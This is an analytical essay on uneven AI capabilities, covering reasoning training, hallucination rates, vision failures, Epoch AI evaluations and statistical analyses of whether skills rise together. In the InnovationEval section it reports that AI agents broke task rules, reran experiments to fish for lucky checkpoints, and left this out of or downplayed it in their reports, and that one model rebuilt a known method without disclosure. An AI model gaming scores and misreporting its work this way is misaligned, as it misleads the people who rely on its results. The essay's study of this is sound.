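GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in training data as well as reinforcement learning. The underlying model was probably much the same, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* names GPT-4o as the foundation of o1 and its successors o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's *o1 system card* lists reasoning data and scientific literature among the key components of the public training data, and also lists paywalled content and specialized archives from partner companies. New scientific text could have raised the chemistry score without any reinforcement learning.

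The reasoning models also used more computing power on each answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Drawing more answers from the same model also raised accuracy, from 74% with one answer per problem to 83% with the most common of 64 answers and 93% when a learned scoring program picked from 1,000. OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum thinking time unless it stated otherwise, so the comparison with GPT-4o combines the effects of training and of more computing power per answer.

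Another comparison in the same publication isolates the effect of practice somewhat better. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming, and its simulated Codeforces rating rose from 1673 to 1807, which moved it from the 89th to the 93rd percentile. OpenAI gave no scores for this version in other subjects, so it is unknown whether the extra training made it worse at them.

The later pairs have the opposite problem, because the model without a long reasoning phase had already learned much of the skill. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on solutions from an earlier model in the R1 series. Qwen3 Instruct solved 70.3% of the 2025 AIME without a separate thinking phase, while GPT-4o had solved about a tenth of the 2024 exam. By 2025, the label "non-reasoning" mostly described how a model answered rather than how its developer had trained it. Comparing these pairs therefore understates what reasoning training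 contributed in mathematics.

### Factual errors about people

Some released models got worse at stating facts. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts concerning people:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more correct claims and more false ones because it makes more claims overall. The figures support this. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 gave a definite answer to about 63% of them and o3 to about 92%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones than o1. OpenAI said more research was needed to find the cause. The smaller o4-mini has less world knowledge, so its result is only partly comparable.

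This regression may come from the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticized, which rewards guessing over "I don't know". A missing check can't explain it, since PersonQA has an answer key. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained o3 with such a rule on factual questions, or whether o3 learned to always give an answer in mathematics and carried that over to factual questions.

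Later models recovered, at least in part. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5 in thinking mode than for o3. This was a different test, which used prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and let the models search the web. Results without web access show the change in guessing more directly. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time, was wrong 75% of the time and declined to answer 1% of the questions. GPT-5's small thinking model was right about as often (22%), but it was wrong only 26% of the time because it declined to answer 52% of the questions.

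R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, down from V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the drop to safety training, which had made R1 refuse some questions, and reported that R1 scored over 70% without that stage. Someone comparing only the two final scores could easily have attributed the drop to reasoning training.

### Complaints about writing

The best-known complaint about writing concerned GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. At a developer town hall the next month, a questioner said it wrote worse than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had "screwed that up". He explained that it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected one thing while working on another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

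Altman's explanation was about priorities and did not mention whether good prose is hard to check. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a company may neglect writing because it is hard to measure. GPT-4.5 answered without a long chain of reasoning, unlike GPT-5.2, but OpenAI also described it as its largest model at the time. More pretraining on a larger network could have made it a better writer, regardless of what OpenAI later did to GPT-5.2.

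Recovery is harder to establish for writing than for facts. Model judges' scores are poor evidence because these judges often prefer machine-written text to an expert's. Convincing evidence would require skilled readers to compare GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and later versions blind, on the same assignments. The measured losses in the table are also small. A drop of 1.4 points on a test graded by a model may be noise, and on another writing test Alibaba's Thinking version beat the Instruct version by about 3 points. There is much stronger evidence that reasoning training improves writing less than other skills than that it makes writing worse.

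### Visual perception

The failures in *Humanity's First Exam* need a different explanation. Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that users had posted on social media after new models came out, and sorted these into logic, vision, arithmetic, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They left out tasks that ask for a picture so that every answer would be text they could grade objectively. Every question therefore has an exact answer, yet 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception.

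Extra reasoning raised scores far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. This makes sense if the mistake happens before the reasoning begins. If a model's encoding of a picture doesn't record which mugs are steaming, the model can spend thousands of tokens reasoning about the number of mugs and still be working from a faulty description. In a text puzzle, the whole problem stays in the prompt, where the model can reread it.

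Reasoning models have improved on some tests that use pictures. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 78.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4o. On MathVista, a set of math problems about figures and charts, o1 scored 73.9% and GPT-4o scored 63.8%. Unlike counting the mugs in a picture, which takes almost no calculation, these questions combine looking at an image with expert knowledge or calculation, so better calculation alone could have produced the gains.

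The 73% figure depends on which questions Kelly and colleagues included. They looked for questions that models fail and also required "shock value", meaning that a failure should look absurd. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues instead that a test of this kind should establish, independently of how models perform, that people can solve the questions. The researchers collected 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, ranging from reading text in images to visual tracking, and removed ambiguous ones. Models again showed consistent weaknesses, so the weakness in vision does not come only from selecting questions that models get wrong.

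Models made some of the errors in Kelly and colleagues' exam even though they could perceive what the question required. The 12 models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored at least 98.5% when one success per question family was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and variants. Practice with rewards should make a model more consistent if it sometimes reads the picture correctly. If its encoding drops the necessary detail every time, as may happen in the rope and patch puzzles described earlier, developers would have to change how the model takes in images.

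### Research work at Epoch AI

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that benchmark scores run ahead of AI's economic effects partly because benchmarks cover only work that is easy to grade, and partly because developers sometimes train models to the benchmark. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, therefore tested models on its own work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

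A second round in November included their successors. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. People graded the office work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark performance.

Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults fit the checkability account, because nobody can write a quick program that decides which of ten findings matters most. They also fit a lack of data, because published articles leave out the findings their authors rejected.

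Missing memory could also account for some of the shortfall. An employee remembers last year's projects and which drafts a manager sent back. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it starts a task with only the information from its training, its prompt and any saved files. A larger reward for good prose would not supply that history. But missing memory is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because a new contractor lacks the same history. Hong also compared models with contractors, as a lower standard, and singles out two Claude models for meeting that standard when analyzing a data center. Giving models and new contractors the same background documents would show how much of the remaining gap comes from context.

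### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's InnovationEval, which has a precise score and requires originality. Agents had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have seen it. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

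Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method made training much slower, and part of its score came from breaking the task's rules. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye credited it with 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

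Both agents had a score to improve, but they still did bad research and exploited the score. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results. Fable 5 wrote during its work that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Sol left them out of its report. Choosing the best of many noisy runs raises a score without improving the method, so anyone who reads only the score will be misled.

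The task can be checked automatically, but each check requires training a model, which can take many hours of processor time. A developer who wanted to reward thousands of attempts at inventing a training method would need to run thousands of these experiments. InnovationEval therefore fails Wei's conditions of speed and scale, even though its answer is a number. The result is compatible with the checkability account if that account includes the time and computation each check takes.

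Knowing the idea already helped the agents, but they still struggled to implement it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the evaluation, and both showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper itself. No model matched the original score. The evaluation uses a single paper, so the percentages could be very different for another invention.

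### Uneven success inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives figures on how the company's own researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help succeeded in an estimated 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but only 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Both figures cover August to mid-October 2026.

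If checkability alone determined competence, we would expect models to do better on serving code than on watching a training run. A program can measure whether serving code runs, whether its outputs are correct and how fast it is, while watching a training run involves judging whether an odd curve is a real problem. But the tasks also differ in length and in how much harm a mistake does, and a large company's serving system is private, so a model has seen little text about it. Scarce training data and long chains of dependent steps could each matter more than a good check.

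The news article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the contrast by describing agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. OpenAI counted only tasks completed without human intervention as successes, so the 75% may include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it.

Performance rose on longer work during the year:

| Estimated time for a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
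|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't separate greater ability from a change in tasks. The selection of tasks also affects comparisons between kinds of task. If researchers give agents only the routine part of monitoring but the hardest part of serving code, an agent that is equally good at both will have different success rates.

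### What a laboratory chooses to train

Two companies can have equally good ways to check a model's work in a subject and still give that subject different amounts of training. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 may be an example. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Astra scored higher overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

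Computers can check work in both subjects, so checkability alone doesn't explain why the order reverses. Different priorities or different training data would explain it. The reversal is suggestive, but the differences are small, and a larger gap would be more convincing. Epoch's overall figure for Fable 5.1 itself varied by two points under the same model name, from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter.

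After reasoning training, DeepSeek's R1 rose from the 59th percentile to the 96th in programming contests but gained only 7 points at repairing real software. Software tests can check both kinds of work, but in a rare first-hand account, DeepSeek explained that tests of repairs take a long time to run. This slowed reinforcement learning, so the company had not applied the method extensively to software repair.

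That example shows why laboratory priorities are so hard to remove from these comparisons. The ease of checking a subject influences whether a company trains for it, and that training raises the score. The company's priorities are therefore partly a result of checkability, rather than a separate cause like an ordinary confounder. Comparing only subjects that received equal training would remove one of the main ways checkability affects scores. But an analyst who ignored training effort would attribute to checkability some gains from training that companies chose for other reasons, such as demand for coding tools.

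It would help if companies published how much reinforcement learning each subject received and why, which they could do without releasing the training data itself. The most informative cases would be subjects whose training changed while the way answers were checked stayed the same. For example, DeepSeek might later train a model as much on software repair as on programming contests. A large gain would mean that R1's weakness at software repair came from the choice of what to train, while a small gain would suggest that repair needs data or skills that rewards alone don't provide.

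## Whether skills rise together across models

Finding out whether a model that is good at one skill is usually good at others takes scores from many models, because comparing two models only shows how their profiles differ. In practice, a model's mathematics score predicts its coding score well, though the two might be only weakly related if every skill needed its own data and its own rewards. Researchers disagree about why the scores are related.

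### Correlations and components

Suppose four models take three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (perfectly in step). For mathematics and coding, we subtract the average of 50 from each score, multiply each model's two results, and add the products, which gives (−30 × −10) + (−10 × −30) + (10 × 10) + (30 × 30) = 1,600. The largest total possible with scores this spread out is 2,000, so the correlation is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8. The correlation between mathematics and vision is also 0.8, and the correlation between coding and vision is 0.6.

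Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, meaning the differences between models. Here the weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for coding and vision, so the sum is close to a plain average. This sum accounts for 82% of the variance. With three unrelated tests and many models, it would account for only about 33%.

The second component is the largest one that is uncorrelated with the first. In the toy table, it is the coding score minus the vision score, and it accounts for 13% of the variance. Models A and D are relatively better at coding, while B and C are relatively better at vision. The component groups the weakest model with the strongest because it measures relative strengths rather than overall ability.

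Researchers call a dominant component a general factor when every test has a positive weight on it. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a single general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

### How strongly benchmark scores agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects rank AI models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models' ranks on a mathematics benchmark therefore predict their ranks in coding almost as well as their ranks on another mathematics benchmark.

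Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose A and B in the toy table are from 2022, and C and D are from 2025. Within each pair, the model that is better at coding is worse at vision. The correlation over all four is still 0.6, because the newer pair beats the older one at both skills. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also shared only five models.

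Model size is another shared influence on scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from model size, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

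Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In the original analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. After Kearns added size to the analysis and put the scores on a different scale, the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But changing the scale without adding size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split came from the new scale, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of a test. This sensitivity to scale is a reason for caution about any exact figure for the strength of a general factor.

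Epoch relies on the agreement between benchmarks to combine them into its capabilities index. The method, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model one capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the single capability number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

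### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same exception in a component analysis of Epoch's data. The largest component explained about half the variance and had a positive weight for every benchmark. The next component was much smaller, barely larger than random data would produce. It had high positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or works through office tasks, and negative weights for two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

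Epoch's analyst first read this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on it, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest. Epoch estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look neater than it would with complete data.

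Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a similar structure in newer and broader data covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were available. In subsets of the data with no missing scores, the general component accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance, and two components together accounted for more than 90%. When they hid half of a model's scores and predicted them using two components, the median error was 4.6 points. However, the median is little guide to the largest errors, which would include any surprising weakness.

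Their smaller component also had Claude models near one end, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5.4 near the other. But it put coding and work with long documents on one side and competition mathematics and web search by agents on the other, whereas Epoch had found agentic work and advanced mathematics on opposite sides. The mathematics tests included two competitions from 2026, so the component may partly separate old tests from new ones. Both analyses found that the models differ in something besides general capability, but they give different accounts of what it is.

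Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than on their general index. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general index.

### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" reading, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" reading, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and the large companies pay to develop them all.

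DeepMind's game-playing programs fit the contingent reading. Early language models fit the deep reading, because they overtook specialized systems at many language tasks without being trained for each one.

Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The large sums that developers spend on practice tasks for particular industries also support this reading, since such tasks would be less necessary if training one skill improved all the others. But a developer might buy these tasks and still find that training on them improves many other skills.

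The two readings could be told apart by testing a skill that no developer has worked on. If there is one deep ability, models should rank on this unusual test much as they do on ordinary ones. If the abilities are separate, the two rankings should be nearly unrelated. Epoch proposes such a test but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they haven't seen its training data, and tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others.

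The experiments with obscure programming languages come close to what Epoch has in mind. Six coding agents that scored similarly on ordinary software repairs got very different results in those languages. This seems to support the view that the abilities are separate, but the agents may have had large differences in general ability that showed up only on the harder test.

Researchers can also give every model the same preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that briefly trains each model on a benchmark's own questions before scoring it. After this training, model rankings agreed much more across related benchmarks. Some of the earlier disagreement had evidently come from how familiar each model was with the task, as the contingent reading would suggest. The agreement that appeared once the models were equally familiar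 with the task fits better with a shared ability. Because the benchmarks were related, the result doesn't show whether the same ability also underlies distant skills.

In the training experiments described earlier, practice in mathematics often helped with code and science but did little for law or medicine. This result falls between the two readings, because similar skills share an ability but developers have to train each group of skills separately. A general factor could still arise without a single ability behind it if every large company trains on roughly the same groups.

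Whether skills rise together matters for forecasts. If abilities are separate, models can keep improving at everything only as long as developers can afford to train them for each skill.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes skills less correlated, the general factor should have weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute makes the most direct claim that it did. He divided models into four periods and analyzed each period separately, using four tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

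| Period | Models | Share of variance in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the final period, the largest component was 1.8 times the size of the next, down from about 15 times at the peak. Krakauer suggests that models that use computing power for long reasoning had begun to separate from models that rely on knowledge learned in training.

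Four models are too few to support this. With four models and four tests, unrelated scores would give a largest component of about 60% on average, because so few models can differ in only a few ways. The 64% result is close to what chance would produce. For the eight models, Krakauer checked and found that unrelated scores exceed about 61% only one time in 20, so the 92% is very unlikely to be chance. Krakauer could not run this check on the final period, and writes that the change "cannot be confirmed statistically".

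Saturation is a separate problem. By mid-2024, leading models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and HumanEval. As scores crowd together near the top, a test distinguishes less well between models, and chance has more effect on their ranking. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the score of a model that solves 92% of such problems on average will vary by about 2 points from one set of 164 to another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a model again can change its score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than 5.

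Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill, each with a random error of 2 points. If models' true scores have a typical spread of 10 points, the correlation between the tests will be about 10² ÷ (10² + 2²), or 0.96. If the spread shrinks to 2 points because all the models are near the maximum score, the correlation falls to 2² ÷ (2² + 2²), or 0.5. Saturation can therefore make a general factor seem to break up when the tests have only become worse at telling models apart.

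Krakauer has better evidence for an earlier decline. Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, to get a set of five tests with seven models in each of the two middle periods. The largest component's share fell from 92% in the first of these periods to 77% in the second, and both figures were far larger than chance would produce. But the second period ended in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models came out, so those models can't have caused the fall. Krakauer attributes it to companies specializing, for example by training some models further on code.

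Even this decline may partly reflect which models were available. The earlier period included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with complete scores. Average scores then rose from 59% to 80%, closer to the maximum. A narrower range of ability lowers correlations, just as saturation does.

When Krakauer instead pooled models from all periods, the largest component's share of the variance on the four original tests never fell below 90%. Pooling has the opposite bias because it mixes old models with new ones. Removing the steady rise in scores over time from the five-test data lowered the share from 90% to 77%, still well above the 40% to 60% that psychologists usually find in people.

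Krakauer also reports that, with the general component removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this to mean that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But most of this pattern is a result of the arithmetic. The general component is nearly an average of the five scores, so removing it leaves each model with some scores above its own average and others below it. With five tests, this forces the typical correlation to about −0.25, even if training on one skill never harmed another.

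Larger samples show a strong general factor well after reasoning models appeared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including the 2025 AIME and a test of agents using a computer's command line. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated strongly with it. The general component was at least as large in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, where 51 of the 84 models were reasoning models.

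There is very little evidence so far that reasoning models broke up the general factor. The 75% figure can't be compared directly with Krakauer's 92%, because the tests, models and statistical methods all differ. A modest decline is still possible, since both of the larger studies pool models of different ages. A fair comparison would give the same unsaturated tests to equal numbers of models from before and after September 2024, with a similar range of ability in each group.

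### Why a general factor doesn't mean even skills

AI can be jagged even when there is a strong general factor, because the two measure different things. If every model's vision score in the toy table were 20 points lower, the average vision score would fall from 50 to 30, but every correlation and component would stay the same, because the calculation begins by subtracting each test's average. If people scored 95 in vision and 10 in mathematics, the models would be extremely jagged by comparison, and the analysis would not show it.

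A task that every model fails has even less effect. If all the models score close to zero, the scores have almost no variance to analyze, and researchers may leave the test out as uninformative. The picture puzzles of Zhang and colleagues are nearly such a case, because even the best model failed most of them.

Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in one study. Besides the factor analysis, they gave ten models a memory game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly. On the easier version, all ten models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 when the game was described in text. When it was shown only in pictures, six scored below 0.05, while people averaged about 0.96. For eight of the ten models, the hard parts of the tests also differed from those that were hard for people.

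The choice of benchmarks hides more of the unevenness. None of the ten in the factor analysis grades prose, and nearly all have answers that a program can check. The apparent general factor could therefore partly reflect the kinds of work that developers can measure and train models to do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's broader collection gives this some support, since the benchmarks least closely tied to general capability included one on safety, one on staying faithful to a source document and one on reading images of documents.

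Correlations can rise while models become more jagged. Suppose every company adds the same amount of reinforcement learning in mathematics and leaves writing alone. All the models move in the same direction, so their ranks may hardly change, but each one is further ahead of people in mathematics than in writing. Researchers can detect that shift only by including people among the test-takers, and a single scale then no longer fits. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales because many models do well on the science questions that most people fail and badly on the abstract puzzles that most people solve.

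## Changes over time in how AI skills compare with human skills

To find out whether models are becoming more or less jagged, researchers need a common unit for scores on different tests, such as a mathematics exam and a picture puzzle. Jaggedness can seem to rise or fall depending on which unit they choose.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measure each score in human standard deviations. Their formula for one task is:

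z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

If people average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 80 has a z-score of 2. Clipping then replaces any z-score beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 3, a z-score of 7 becomes 3 and one of −5 becomes −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all tasks. A smooth model, which beats or trails people by the same margin on every task, has an index of 0.

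Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models, using the 2025 AIME and the colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
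| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles and 0.30 in mathematics, so the distance shrank and the index fell.

The example only demonstrates the calculation, and Morris and colleagues leave the measurement of real models to later research. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and these two were likely to show a smoother profile because a perfect AIME score has a z-score of only 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had little left to gain in mathematics but much to gain on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, no matter how badly it did at everything else.

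Adding one more task can reverse the result. If both models had also taken a test on which they scored three standard deviations below people, the index would rise from 2.05 to 2.19, because Gemini 3 Pro would have improved at two tasks and not changed on the third. The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues treat AIME takers as experts, but compare the puzzle scores with those of people in general. Against average adults, both models would look far more superhuman in mathematics, and both indexes would be higher unless clipping limited them.

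### How clipping can reverse a trend

Clipping the z-scores keeps one extreme result from dominating the index. It also gives a finite score to tasks that no person can do, for which the z-score could otherwise be infinite. Morris and colleagues concede that any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a human level such as the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above average.

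As models improve, more of their scores pass the limit. Suppose a model has z-scores of 3 and 1 on two tasks, and its successor has 8 and 3:

| Method | Older model | Newer model | Index, older | Index, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 3 and 1 | 8 and 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Clipping at 3 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 |

The newer model is much more uneven, but clipping makes its profile look perfectly smooth. The difference between 3 and 8 matters to someone using the index to watch for a sudden superhuman skill at hacking, but not to someone using it to find tasks where a model still falls short of people.

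Clipping can also hide progress on easy tasks. Nearly everyone gets these right, so the standard deviation of human scores is small. If people average 96% at counting objects in pictures, with a standard deviation of 2 points, any score below 90% is more than three standard deviations below the mean. A model that improved from 10% to 89% would keep a clipped z-score of −3 throughout. The elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* could easily cause this problem.

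Unclipped scores aren't a neutral measure either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each extra unit would represent the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Human standard deviations give different tasks a common unit, but a step from 7 to 8 standard deviations has little clear meaning when no person performs at either level. A trend is therefore more convincing if it appears under several reasonable measures.

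### Ten cognitive domains in GPT-4 and GPT-5

A broader pair of profiles comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide cognition into ten domains based on a leading psychological theory. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total of 100%. The table shows their scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

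| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles jagged but don't calculate how their unevenness changed. The standard deviation of the ten scores rises from 2.7 to 3.1, so GPT-5 is more uneven in absolute terms. But the average score more than doubles, from 2.7 to 5.7, so the standard deviation falls from 0.99 to 0.55 times the average.

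Other reasonable calculations give still other answers:

| Measure of unevenness | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 3.1 | Rises |
| Standard deviation ÷ average score | 0.99 | 0.55 | Falls |
| Standard deviation ÷ average shortfall from 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | Rises |
| Standard deviation ÷ largest possible for that average | 0.60 | 0.63 | Almost level |

The last row adjusts for the limits of the scale. Scores between 0 and 10 can't spread out much when their average is close to either end. For an average of m, the largest possible standard deviation is about √(m × (10 − m)), which is 4.4 for GPT-4 and 5.0 for GPT-5. Both models' standard deviations are about 60% of the maximum, so most of the rise could reflect GPT-5's average being near the middle of the scale.

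The limit of 10 also hides differences above the level of educated adults. A model that at least matched educated adults in all ten domains would have a spread of 0, even if it were far better than any mathematician in one domain and merely adequate in the others. If models keep improving in every domain, the spread on this scale must eventually reach 0.

The scores for individual domains are better evidence about causes than the summary is. Mathematics rose by 6 points and on-the-spot reasoning by 7, as we would expect if training with automatic checks helped most. Auditory processing also rose by 6 points, but probably more because OpenAI gave its models ways to take in and produce sound than because of such training. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, stayed at 0. More reinforcement learning before release would not provide this ability, because a model's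 weights normally stay fixed afterward. The comparison covers only two models, both well behind those of late 2026.

### People as test-takers on four scales

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared people and models directly in its four-scale version of the Epoch index, which it published around the start of September 2026. It put nine groups of people into the same statistical analysis as the models, from average adults up to committees of experts. Each person or model has four abilities, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions:

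expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are their weights in the benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. g is the score from pure guessing, which is 0.25 for four-option questions. The S-shaped curve σ is the same as in the original index. Because the abilities add up, a strong one can make up for a weak one.

The lab named the four scales after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

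| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
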